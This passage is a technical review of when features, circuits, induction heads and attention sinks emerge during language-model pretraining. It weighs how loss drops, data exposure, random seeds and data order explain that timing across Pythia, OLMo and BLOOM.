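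New features also become important after the behavior has stopped improving. Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rises from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stays steady. Yet among the 100 features that affect agreement most, many matter almost only at 4 billion tokens and many others almost only at 286 billion. The comparisons include no checkpoint between those two, so they can't show when the later features replaced the earlier ones.

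### From one language to several

BLOOM, a multilingual model, provides the evidence that features for single languages come before features shared between languages. After 6 billion tokens, BLOOM-1B has a feature for main verbs that responds only to English, and one for the fragment "ev" that responds to French, Portuguese and Spanish. The features that work across languages at this stage are mainly for punctuation. Later checkpoints have more features for meanings shared between languages, such as one for "boss" that responds to "chief", "jefe" and their equivalents in other languages.

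To measure this change, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features most important for number agreement in each language and counted how many the languages shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, fell slightly at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and was much higher at 341 billion, so the model didn't move steadily from separate to shared features. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages even at the end, and most of what Hindi shared was punctuation or parentheses.

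Some of the labeled features don't fit the proposed order. A feature for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que" responds to five languages, but its effect is split about equally across the three checkpoints, so it was already important at 6 billion tokens. The method may also hide some of the change. If a feature began in English and spread to French, a crosscoder would not show it as a single feature that gradually gained a language.

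### Circuits for particular tasks

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied when whole circuits form. They measured how well Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters performed four tasks, and looked for the circuits behind them in models of up to 2.8 billion. One task is indirect object identification. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". In another, Greater-Than, the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

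At each checkpoint, they estimated how much corrupting each connection between components would affect performance. The smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of performance was taken as the circuit, and they scored its attention heads for known behaviors. In most model sizes, induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, and Greater-Than performance follows immediately. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", emerge at about the same time and also support Greater-Than. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, emerge between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or at the same time as the ability to identify indirect objects.

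This method is not well suited to finding heads that form long before they are useful. Tigges and colleagues scored only heads inside the circuits they found, and they note that the circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does poorly on the task, are generally not meaningful. If a name-mover head existed well before the model could use it for this task, the curve might not include its early history.

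Larger Pythia models did not consistently learn these tasks earlier. Models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned indirect object identification fastest, while the learning curves of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models were more like that of Pythia-160M. On Greater-Than, all models above 160 million parameters learned at roughly the same rate. The Pythia models share their training data, so this similar timing may not hold for models trained on other data.

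### Induction heads before attention sinks

Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. This behavior is called an attention sink. Xu counts a head as a sink if the first token gets at least 30 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, and if no other pattern Xu tests fits the head better. The table shows the share of all heads that meet this definition.

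| Tokens (billions) | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.9% | – | – |
| 20 to 23 | – | 0% | 3.5% |
| 80 | 46.1% | – | – |
| 104 to 117 | – | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 | – | 70.3% | – |
| 300 to 419 | 57.8% | – | 50.8% |

Xu compares when a model has at least three induction heads with when half its heads are sinks. OLMo 1B has three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, and half its heads are sinks by 264 billion, 11.5 times as many tokens. For OLMoE, the figures are 20 billion and 419 billion, a factor of 21.

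These factors partly reflect the choice of milestones, because having three induction heads is an early stage and having sinks in half of all heads is a late one. If the sink milestone were 10% of heads instead, the factor for OLMoE would fall to about 2. OLMoE's very first checkpoint already has both induction heads and some sinks, so it doesn't show which appeared first. OLMo 1B gives clearer evidence, because it had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens while its share of sinks was still 0% at 52 billion. However, Xu also mentions a first sink in OLMo 1B at 10 billion tokens, which is not entirely consistent with that 0% figure.

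Xu says OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on DCLM, a corpus of web text, and limits the claim about order to models trained on it. Bayazit and colleagues say OLMo 1B was trained on Dolma, a different corpus. They may have used another release of the model, but it would be unwise to attribute the order to DCLM.

In Pythia-1B, the milestones for three induction heads and for 10% sinks both fall on step 3000, so either could have come first. Xu's extra measurement at step 1000 doesn't include sinks.

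In all three models, sinks appear first in middle layers and never in the first two layers. OLMoE has sinks in several middle layers (7 to 10, 12 and 13, counting from zero) at 20 billion tokens but none in layer 2 until about 2.5 trillion.

### What follows the formation of sinks

Attention moves information between positions, and its effects can build up over many layers. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) examines how much a head's attention pattern could amplify differences between positions if it were applied repeatedly. Li treats the pattern as a matrix and subtracts the part that sends everything to the first token, which every head has because no head can attend to later tokens. When the remaining matrix is applied repeatedly, its effect eventually dies out but may grow first. The Kreiss constant gives a lower bound on that growth.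 Li calls a head damped if its constant is well below the value for the same attention weights shuffled within each row.

Sink heads are strongly damped, and Li tracked this damping across 13 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In Pythia-410M, the typical head was no more damped than its shuffled version until 1.1 billion tokens. The damping reached 14% of its final depth by 2.1 billion tokens and half by 8.4 billion. In Pythia-160M, it reached half its final depth by 4.2 billion tokens. Most of the damping therefore developed after the previous-token and induction heads had formed.

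Li also compared the timing of the two changes within single heads, dating each change to the checkpoint at which it reached half its final size. In Pythia-410M, the sink pattern formed before the damping or at the same checkpoint in 202 of 213 damped heads (95%). In Pythia-160M, it did so in 15 of 19 (79%), below the 90% standard Li had set in advance. Because these counts include ties, the result shows that damping rarely comes before the sink, but not that it usually comes after.

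We can't tell from these dates whether induction heads form before sinks in Pythia. If damping comes with or after the sink pattern, sinks could form early even though damping appears late. Li also found that induction heads themselves attend mostly to the first token in ordinary text and shift away from it when the text contains a repetition. Xu measured attention at a repeated token, where an induction head has something to copy, and so may have missed heads that act as sinks only when there is nothing to copy.

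### Features of the readout

The crosscoders of Ge and Bayazit describe a middle layer, whereas He and colleagues fitted theirs to the readout. A readout feature is a direction shared by the readout vectors of a group of tokens, so it raises or lowers the scores of the whole group.

The burst of change in Pythia's readout between steps 512 and 1600 happened close to when most middle-layer features begin. To test whether unrelated changes had merely coincided, He and colleagues randomly shifted the timing of each measure of change. The observed peak was larger than chance would usually produce in all three Pythia sizes (*p* = 0.005 for the 160-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, and 0.04 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model). OLMo-2-7B also seemed to change the most early in training, between steps 9000 and 28,000, but this could be chance (*p* = 0.12).

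Word categories become readable at about the same time. Using the readout vectors of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues trained probes to recognize 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals. All 35 were readable by step 1000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1000. In Pythia-1B, the categories became readable between steps 128 and 2000. These results are compatible with Bayazit and colleagues' finding of mostly word fragments in the middle layer at 1 billion tokens, because the probes test whether a category can be recovered from many directions together, which doesn't require the model to have a single feature for it.

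Readout features don't grow in the same order across models. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, some fade early, some persist and others emerge late. Nearly all persist in Pythia-6.9B, and most emerge late in OLMo-2-7B. The results also depend heavily on which checkpoints the crosscoder is fitted to. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features fade early in the main crosscoder, but only 0.02% do in one fitted to checkpoints from step 256 onwards. As in the middle layer, the features that fade seem to come mostly from the very start of training.

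These results are also relevant to estimates of when task circuits form. He et al. point out that Tigges et al. scored heads by their effects through the readout, which was still changing. Name-mover heads, for example, might have been copying names before the readout could turn those names into predictions.

### Which orders recur?

The best evidence on variation between runs concerns number agreement. Yao and colleagues tested ten runs of Pythia-410M that started from different random parameters, and one run of Pythia-1B. At step 512, all eleven models still assigned higher probability to singular verbs regardless of the subject, and all got less than 2% of sentence pairs right. By step 2000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9% and a minimum of 88.5%. Agreement therefore emerged between 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens in all eleven runs. The number of neurons needed for it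 tended to fall afterwards, so the pattern of correct behavior followed by a smaller circuit also recurs across runs.

Induction heads also seem to form at a consistent point in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with six combinations of batch size and context length, using three random seeds for each. The timing varied little between seeds and could be predicted from batch size and context length. All Pythia models use the same batch size and context length, which may help explain why induction heads appear at similar times in models of different sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that heads that seem to help with ambiguous words also start to form at similar times in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M.

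Other abilities are less regular. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* studies repeated Pythia runs at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In these runs, some capabilities appear suddenly when a model learns the attention pattern they need, and the timing varies randomly between runs. Two such capabilities could appear in either order, so a single run would be a poor guide to which usually comes first.

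The widest comparison across model families, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), measured behavior on 91 tasks in nine models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families. For each model, it ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned to copy first, then to perform many simple string operations, extract facts from a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Tasks that combine two operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", usually came after the separate operations.

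The consistency across models disappeared when Liu and colleagues dated each task to the point where a model reached a given fraction of its own best accuracy. The shared order may therefore partly reflect difficulty, because accuracy on a task that is hard for every model will reach a fixed threshold late, or never, in all of them. The checkpoints were also roughly 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far to show the order of anything Pythia learns in its first few billion tokens.

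The table lists the main orders and the models in which researchers have observed them.

| Order | Source | Models | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token before induction | Ge and colleagues; *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* | Pythia-160M, 410M and 6.9B | One |
| Plural nouns before the phrases that follow them | Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M | One |
| Word fragments before grammatical classes | Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B | One |
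| Single-language before cross-lingual features | Bayazit and colleagues | BLOOM-1B | One |
| Induction heads before attention sinks | Xu | OLMo 1B; only for the later growth of sinks in OLMoE | One |
| Sink pattern before or together with damping | Li | Pythia-410M; less reliably in Pythia-160M | One |
| Correct agreement before a smaller circuit | Yao and colleagues | Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B | Ten for 410M, one for 1B |
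| Copying before arithmetic with several steps | Liu and colleagues | Nine models from four families | One |

The best supported order between two internal mechanisms is that previous-token mechanisms form before induction mechanisms, because this order appears in both heads and features and at three model sizes. But all three models are from the Pythia family, and the evidence comes from one training run of each. Researchers could test the order more widely by scoring both kinds of head at steps 512, 1000 and 2000 in the ten runs of Pythia-410M that Yao and colleagues used.

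## Do loss drops or data exposure explain when a feature appears?

A feature that improves many predictions at once should lower the loss when it forms, so a sudden drop in the loss is a good place to look for new features. The drop is an effect of the feature, so it can help date the feature but doesn't explain why it formed then. The amount of relevant text the model has seen is a more likely cause. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn something, features for common patterns should appear early and features for rare ones late.

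### The bump that accompanies induction heads

The best-known link between a loss drop and a circuit comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, the loss curve has a visible bump between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, where the loss briefly falls faster. Throughout the rest of training, the loss falls more and more slowly.

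Induction heads form in the same period. So does most of the models' in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measure by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference is less than 0.15 nats before the bump and about 0.4 nats after it, and then stays there for the rest of training. (A nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms.)

Losses on single tokens show that, in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models get much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They also get worse at the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before and the models now give that name too high a probability.

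Coinciding in time is weak evidence that induction heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the previous token, which normally comes from a previous-token head. They instead mixed each head's key at position $j$ with its key at the position before:

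$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a trainable number for head $h$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. With this change, even one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it earlier.

The strongest evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning is that removing them from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of it. The other three arguments are less direct: some induction heads also match more abstract patterns, their known mechanism could plausibly support such matching, and small and large models behave similarly.

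The case is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their largest models, and had only about 15 checkpoints of them, so two changes could easily seem to coincide. They also suggest that something else might cause both changes. For example, a model might learn to combine heads from different layers at the bump, which would allow induction heads and several other mechanisms to form at once.

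Other models have similar drops. In Singh and colleagues' synthetic task, the loss falls suddenly as the induction circuit forms, and *Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes a two-stage drop in BERT, a model that fills in masked words. But in these cases researchers started from a drop or a known circuit, so the results can't show how many features form without a drop.

### The steepest fall comes before most features

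Most of Pythia's features begin to form after the steepest part of the drop in loss. The loss falls fastest at the very start of training, but crosscoders show that most features begin to form at around step 1000.

Ge and colleagues investigated what Pythia learns before then by comparing its predictions with two simple kinds of statistics. Unigram frequencies are how often each token occurs, and bigram frequencies are how often each token follows another. They estimated both from 10 million tokens of text, and measured how far the model's distribution $P$ was from the real one, $Q$, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

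$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. For bigrams, $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of a token given the one before it. In both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, the two divergences fell quickly to low values early in training. At the same time, the loss approached the entropy of these distributions, which is the lowest loss a model could reach if it knew only these frequencies. The early fall in the loss therefore seems to come mostly from learning which tokens and pairs of tokens are common.

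Ge and colleagues also measured how much of the activation space the features fill. If $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at some checkpoint and $\hat d_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

This measure is 1 if the feature is at right angles to all the others, and smaller the more it overlaps with them. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, and in Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the number of dimensions. Ge and colleagues think the features present at initialization are squeezed together to make room for the new ones. However, the measure depends on decoder norms, so if the crosscoder registers weak features too late, this change will also appear later than it happened.

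The model already has some useful features during the early phase. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues' probe for whether the subject was singular or plural was nearly perfect by step 512. A model could represent a lot of grammar by then without lowering the loss much, particularly if its readout can't yet use the information.

Features also continue to form long after the loss bump. If the bump occurred at the same number of tokens in Pythia as in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, it would fall between about steps 1200 and 2400, but Ge and colleagues date most induction features to steps 10,000 to 100,000. Some features form abruptly, so an abrupt change inside the model can evidently leave the overall loss curve smooth.

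### How averaging hides separate drops

The loss curve averages over all tokens, which makes sudden changes hard to see. Suppose a model learns one new skill every 100 steps, and each skill suddenly lowers the loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens. The average loss falls by only 0.01 nats each time, so over 10,000 steps the curve looks like a steady decline even though it consists entirely of sudden drops. The bump for induction heads is visible because repeated text is common.

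Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to recover such drops by splitting the loss by example and by direction in parameter space. Splitting by example is not enough because one prediction can depend on several skills. To get the second digit of 457 + 268 = 725, for instance, a model has to add 5 and 6 and also carry a 1 from the last column. If it learns to add and to carry at different times, the loss on that digit combines two drops.

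Their method, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), has three steps:

1. **Choose the directions.** At a series of checkpoints, they find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, which are the leading eigenvectors of its matrix of second derivatives. Each new direction must be at right angles to those already chosen. They later drop directions along which the average loss rose over training, because these may reflect oscillation.
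2. **Split the change in loss.** For each example $x$ and direction $b$, they estimate how much the loss changed because the parameters $\theta$ moved along $b$ between two checkpoints:

$$\text{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_t) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle + \frac{\lambda_t(x,b)}{2}\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle^2$$

3. **Group the examples.** Adding up these changes gives each example a separate loss curve for each direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, on the assumption that they depend on the same newly learned skill.

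The formula's first term is the slope of the loss along $b$ multiplied by the distance moved. The second term corrects for the curvature $\lambda_t(x,b)$. Computing this curvature for every example would take too long, so the paper estimates it from the curvature of the average loss.

They first tested the method on a 9-million-parameter transformer trained to add three-digit numbers, measuring the loss on 5,000 output digits every 20 steps. The model's average loss levels off around step 1000, so they counted a cluster as a hidden breakthrough if the "break" in its curves, the point of greatest acceleration, came after that step on average. The table compares POLCA with three simpler ways of grouping the same digits.

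| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss change due to single parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The criterion behind the 35.5% figure identifies late changes, but not necessarily sudden ones, because even a slowly changing curve has a point of greatest acceleration. When applied as written to a falling curve, the formula picks out the end of a drop rather than its start.

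The recovery of carrying is better evidence, since the method had no information about which digits involved a carry. One of the two leading directions alone gave a cluster in which 90% of the digits involved a carry, so the result probably isn't just due to the method producing more clusters and therefore having more chances to produce a pure one.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One cluster contained places where the next word is "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases in apposition and rose for similar phrases not in apposition, such as items in a list. Opposite changes like these partly cancel when the loss is averaged. When the researchers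 clustered the ordinary loss curves, they found sudden changes only very early in training.

These results support the idea that a smooth loss curve can hide many separate drops, but only for three-layer models. The method needs very frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, so it would not work in this form on the public Pythia checkpoints, which are a thousand steps apart for most of training.

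It also identifies groups of predictions that improve together rather than features in the activations. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a feature at "to" that represents "keys" as plural barely helps to predict the next token, so even a perfect decomposition of the loss at "to" would not reveal when that feature forms. It could be detected only through later predictions, such as "are" after "cabinet", if the model uses the feature there.

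### Frequent facts and linear features

Facts are convenient for testing the effect of exposure because researchers can count how often a model has seen them. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when a model comes to linearly represent each of 24 factual relations, such as the one between countries and their largest cities.

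In "Miles Davis plays the", the model has to get from a vector for Miles Davis to one that predicts "trumpet". Let $s$ be the subject's vector in a middle layer and $o$ the final vector that produces the answer. Merullo and colleagues approximate the model's computation by

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

They estimate $W$ and $b$ by averaging the model's derivatives over eight examples of the relation. If the relation is linear, the same $W$ and $b$ should work for other musicians. To test this, they use $W$ and $b$ to edit the vector for Miles Davis to try to make the model answer "guitar" instead. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that succeed.

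They measured these scores at eight checkpoints of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, they also counted how often each fact's subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence so far. For GPT-J, they could only compare the final scores with counts for the whole dataset.

Causality correlated strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences (*r* = 0.82), and less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred on its own. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. This held even at the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, so a relation that was frequent enough was very likely to be linear by then.

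At any single checkpoint, all 24 relations have had the same number of training steps, so the amount of training can't explain why only some of them are linear. But Merullo and colleagues didn't change the frequency of any fact, so the cause could be something correlated with frequency. For example, relations that involve countries may also occur in more varied contexts than relations that involve stars.

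The counts also don't determine when a model knows a fact. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples, although a star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. Its causality score for that relation was 44%. For foods and their countries of origin, causality was higher than accuracy at one stage of training, at 65% compared with 42%. The threshold is therefore at most a guide to when a linear map forms, and it differs by a factor of four between the two OLMo models.

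A threshold of a few thousand examples would also be far too low for grammar. Each Pythia step contains about 2 million tokens, which must include thousands of plural subjects. If a few thousand were enough, subject-verb agreement would appear within the first few steps. It appears after step 512, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain the delay.

### Four clocks that advance together

Within one training run, several possible causes change at the same time. Each Pythia step adds the same number of tokens. A pattern that occurs in 1% of sequences appears about ten times per step, so the model has seen it some 10,000 times by step 1000. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, follows a fixed schedule, rising during a warm-up period and then declining. A feature that appears at step 1000 can therefore also be described as appearing after 2.1 billion tokens,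 after 10,000 examples or during the warm-up, and each description suggests a different cause.

The learning rate is a plausible explanation for the timing in Pythia, because most features begin to form during the warm-up. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained probes for seven linguistic tasks and measured how far the probes' directions turned between checkpoints. The rate of turning roughly followed the learning rate, peaking around step 2000, near the end of the warm-up, and then declining. The fast change at that point might therefore partly reflect larger weight updates rather than the onset of a new kind of learning. Olsson and colleagues checked for this problem in their own models and found that the bump in the loss didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate.

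Pythia models of all sizes see the same data in the same order. Comparing sizes can therefore show whether exposure alone determines when a feature appears, though it can't separate these measures of training progress. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained the four smallest sizes and saved many extra checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, the strongest induction head reached an attention score of 0.51 by about step 800 (1.7 billion tokens). In the 14-million-parameter model, the score only began to rise at around step 1000 and was 0.43 at about step 2000 (4.2 billion tokens). Both models had seen the same text at step 800, so when the head forms must also depend on the model.

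Timing also differs between model suites. OLMo 1B processes about as many tokens per step as Pythia-1B, but it reaches Xu's milestone of three induction heads between 10 and 23 billion tokens, while Pythia reaches it between 1.07 and 6.29 billion. As a share of the whole run, the ranges overlap, at 0.3% to 0.8% for OLMo and 0.4% to 2.1% for Pythia. The amount of training still to come can affect a model only through settings that developers adapt to the planned length, such as the learning rate. The two models also differ in architecture and data, so this comparison can't identify the cause.

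Other comparisons separate some of the clocks but leave others tied together.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Relations of different frequency at one checkpoint | Exposure, and the relations themselves | Model, steps, tokens, learning rate |
| Runs with different batch sizes | Tokens per step | Mixture of text |
| Retraining with chosen text removed or repeated | Exposure to that text | Number of steps, learning rate |
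| Runs from other random seeds | Initial parameters, data order | Steps, tokens, learning rate, exposure to common patterns |
| Runs on sorted text | When the model sees each kind of text | Steps, total tokens, learning rate |

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that batch size helps predict when induction heads form, so the number of tokens or steps they take to form in one setup may not apply to another.

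### Removing and repeating chosen text

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that exposure affects the date of a circuit. They first estimated how much each training sequence contributed to an induction head. For a sequence $z$, its influence score is

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top \, \hat H^{-1} \, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the parameters of that head alone, $L(z)$ is the loss on the sequence, and $\hat H$ is an approximation of the loss's curvature. $f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the right token on random repeated sequences. A sequence has a high score if training on it would increase $f$ by changing the head's parameters.

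For Pythia-14M, Chen and colleagues scored all 1,024,000 sequences from training steps 1000 to 1999 and selected the top 100,000. They then retrained the model either without the gradients from these sequences or with extra copies of them inserted at step 900. Removing the sequences delayed or weakened the induction head, and repeating them made it form faster. Removing or repeating the same number of random sequences had little effect. They found the same pattern for previous-token heads and in the three other model sizes.

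The most influential sequences were highly repetitive. Many came from code, XML or LaTeX, and some were meaningless strings of repeated characters. This makes sense for a head that completes repetitions, but repeated phrases don't seem to fully explain the sequences' influence. Inserting sequences matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy and source had a weaker effect than inserting the selected ones.

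Chen and colleagues found no surge of repetitive text that would explain when the head formed. Influential sequences were spread evenly over the period they studied. They also replaced the influential sequences in steps 1400 to 1500, when the head was forming, with influential ones from steps 1000 to 1100, 1300 to 1400 or 1900 to 2000. All three sets worked better than random replacements.

They conclude that the model accumulates evidence steadily and that the head forms once it has seen enough. But the induction score still rose noticeably when they ignored the gradients from a random 95% of sequences during the emergence period, which left about 51 of the 1,024 sequences in each step. If progress were proportional to the number of examples, it should have slowed to about a twentieth of its usual rate. The number of steps may therefore matter too, or a full batch may contain far more examples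 than the head needs.

The interventions changed how fast the heads formed, but induction scores eventually reached similar levels with and without them. Exposure to particular text therefore affects when an induction head forms more than whether it forms. Even the effect on speed was moderate in some experiments. Adding artificial repetitive text, modeled on the sequences that mattered most for Pythia-14M, raised the four models' induction scores by 10% to 16% by the end of the period studied.

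In-context learning changed along with the heads, improving when Chen and colleagues repeated the influential text and getting worse when they removed it. This supports Olsson and colleagues' explanation for the bump. However, repetitive text could also train other mechanisms for using context, and Chen and colleagues accept that such a hidden cause is possible.

The influence score covers only the induction head's own parameters, so it misses text that helps the head indirectly by training the previous-token head it relies on. In Pythia-160M, one induction head lost 0.26 of its score under intervention while others gained. A change in when one head forms therefore doesn't always mean that the model acquired the ability earlier or later.

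### What other seeds and data orders add

If a feature formed at step 1000 because of a particular batch of text or set of initial parameters, it should form at a different step when the run is repeated with different ones. Van der Wal and colleagues made this test possible by training the PolyPythias, nine additional models at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They varied the initial parameters and the order of the data together.

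The timing varied little between model sizes or seeds. Probes for parts of speech, syntactic dependencies and other linguistic properties began to improve around step 1000 and improved quickly until about step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each run into five phases, based on properties of the parameters such as their average size. In the 160-million-parameter models, the first transition came at step 2000 in every run and the second at about step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 800 steps. The main exceptions were two runs at 410 million parameters, in which the loss spiked and performance dropped.

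This makes it unlikely that one document or one set of starting values determines when these broad changes happen. But it is weak evidence about exposure, because shuffling the data barely changes how often a common pattern has appeared by a given step. If the occurrences are scattered independently, a pattern with an expected count of 10,000 will vary between shuffles by about 100, or 1%. A fact with an expected count of 10 will vary by about 3, or nearly a third. New seeds could therefore reveal an effect of exposure on rare facts, but are much less likely to reveal one on common patterns such as plural nouns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that some capabilities do appear at random times in these runs, but the main runs can't show whether the starting values or the data order is responsible, because both change together.

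Sorting the data changes exposure much more. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same sequences in random order and in three sorted orders, based on how early people learn the words, how common the words are and how varied the verbs are. They kept all other settings fixed and trained each model for 300 billion tokens. Sorting also changed when the models saw text from each source. In the order based on word frequency, for example, more of the GitHub text came early and more of the general web text came late.

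The models went through the same sequence of phases whatever the data order, but spent different amounts of time in each. This suggests that data order affects the timing of broad changes more than their sequence. But Elgaar and Amiri defined the phases by 14 statistics of the parameters and fixed the number of phases at five in advance. Individual features could have formed in a different order without changing the phases. Sorting the data by vocabulary also doesn't isolate exposure to any one pattern.

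To separate the effects of initial parameters and data order, researchers need runs that change only one of them. The PolyPythias include a few such runs of a model with 160 million parameters. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to study how much different kinds of text contribute at each stage of training. The broad pattern was the same in all of these runs, though changing the data order perhaps made slightly more difference than changing the initial parameters.

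*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used the variants that start from the same parameters but see the data in different orders, and added two models that see the data in the same order but start from different parameters. It used these models to study how preferences pass from one model to another, not when features form.

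## If one feature forms before another, does the second depend on it?

If feature B can't form without feature A, A has to form before B or at the same time. But A may also form first because it is easier to learn, or because the training text contains more examples of it.

The order can also come from the thresholds researchers choose. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts an induction head as formed when its attention score reaches 50, a previous-token head at 100 and an attention sink at 30. If an induction head and a previous-token head improved at the same rate, the induction head would get the earlier date. But the thresholds can't explain the whole order in that study, because attention sinks have the lowest threshold and still form later than the other two.

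### What repeated runs can rule out

Suppose researchers train ten models from different random seeds, and A forms before B in all ten. If either order were equally likely in each run, the probability of this result would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

or about 1 in 1,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. But the result doesn't count against the explanation that A is easier to learn, because A would be easier in every run.

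For example, suppose A takes 1,000 steps to learn on average and B takes 3,000, each with a standard deviation of 200 steps, and neither affects the other. The gap between them then averages 2,000 steps, with a standard deviation of about 283. B would come first only if the gap were about seven standard deviations below average, so A would come first in practically every run. Seeing that order even in a thousand runs therefore wouldn't show whether B depends on A.

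The variation between runs is a little more informative. If B starts to form only once A exists, B should be late in the runs where A is late, whereas in the example above the two dates are unrelated. But a correlation wouldn't show that B depends on A either, since unlucky initial parameters could slow everything the model learns.

An earlier feature may even hinder a later one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. These probabilities differed between sequences, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. The models first learned to use the frequencies of single tokens, then switched abruptly to the correct solution, which uses the frequencies of pairs. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the simpler solution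 may delay the correct one, even though it looks like a step towards it.

To find out whether B depends on A, researchers have to change A while the model trains and see what happens to B. The table lists the possible results.

| Change during training | What happens to B | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent A | B never forms | B needs A |
| Prevent A | B forms later | A helps B but isn't essential |
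| Prevent A | B forms at the usual time | A came first for another reason |
| Prevent A | B forms earlier | A was holding B back |
| Supply A from the start | B forms earlier | B was waiting for A |
| Supply A from the start | B forms at the usual time | Something else determines when B forms |

All of these readings assume that the change affects only A, which is hard to achieve in practice.

### Why removing a feature from the finished model is not enough

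Removing A from a finished model and checking whether B still works takes much less compute. This experiment, called ablation, shows whether B depends on A in the finished model, but not whether the model needed A to learn B.

Removing feature A from a trained model doesn't reliably show whether feature B needed A to form. B may have needed A only while it was forming, in which case removing A later does no harm. Or B may have formed without A, and the rest of the model may have adapted to A's presence since then. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* compares such a feature to a human tailbone, since it no longer has a use but other parts of the network have become so entangled with it that removing it still causes damage.

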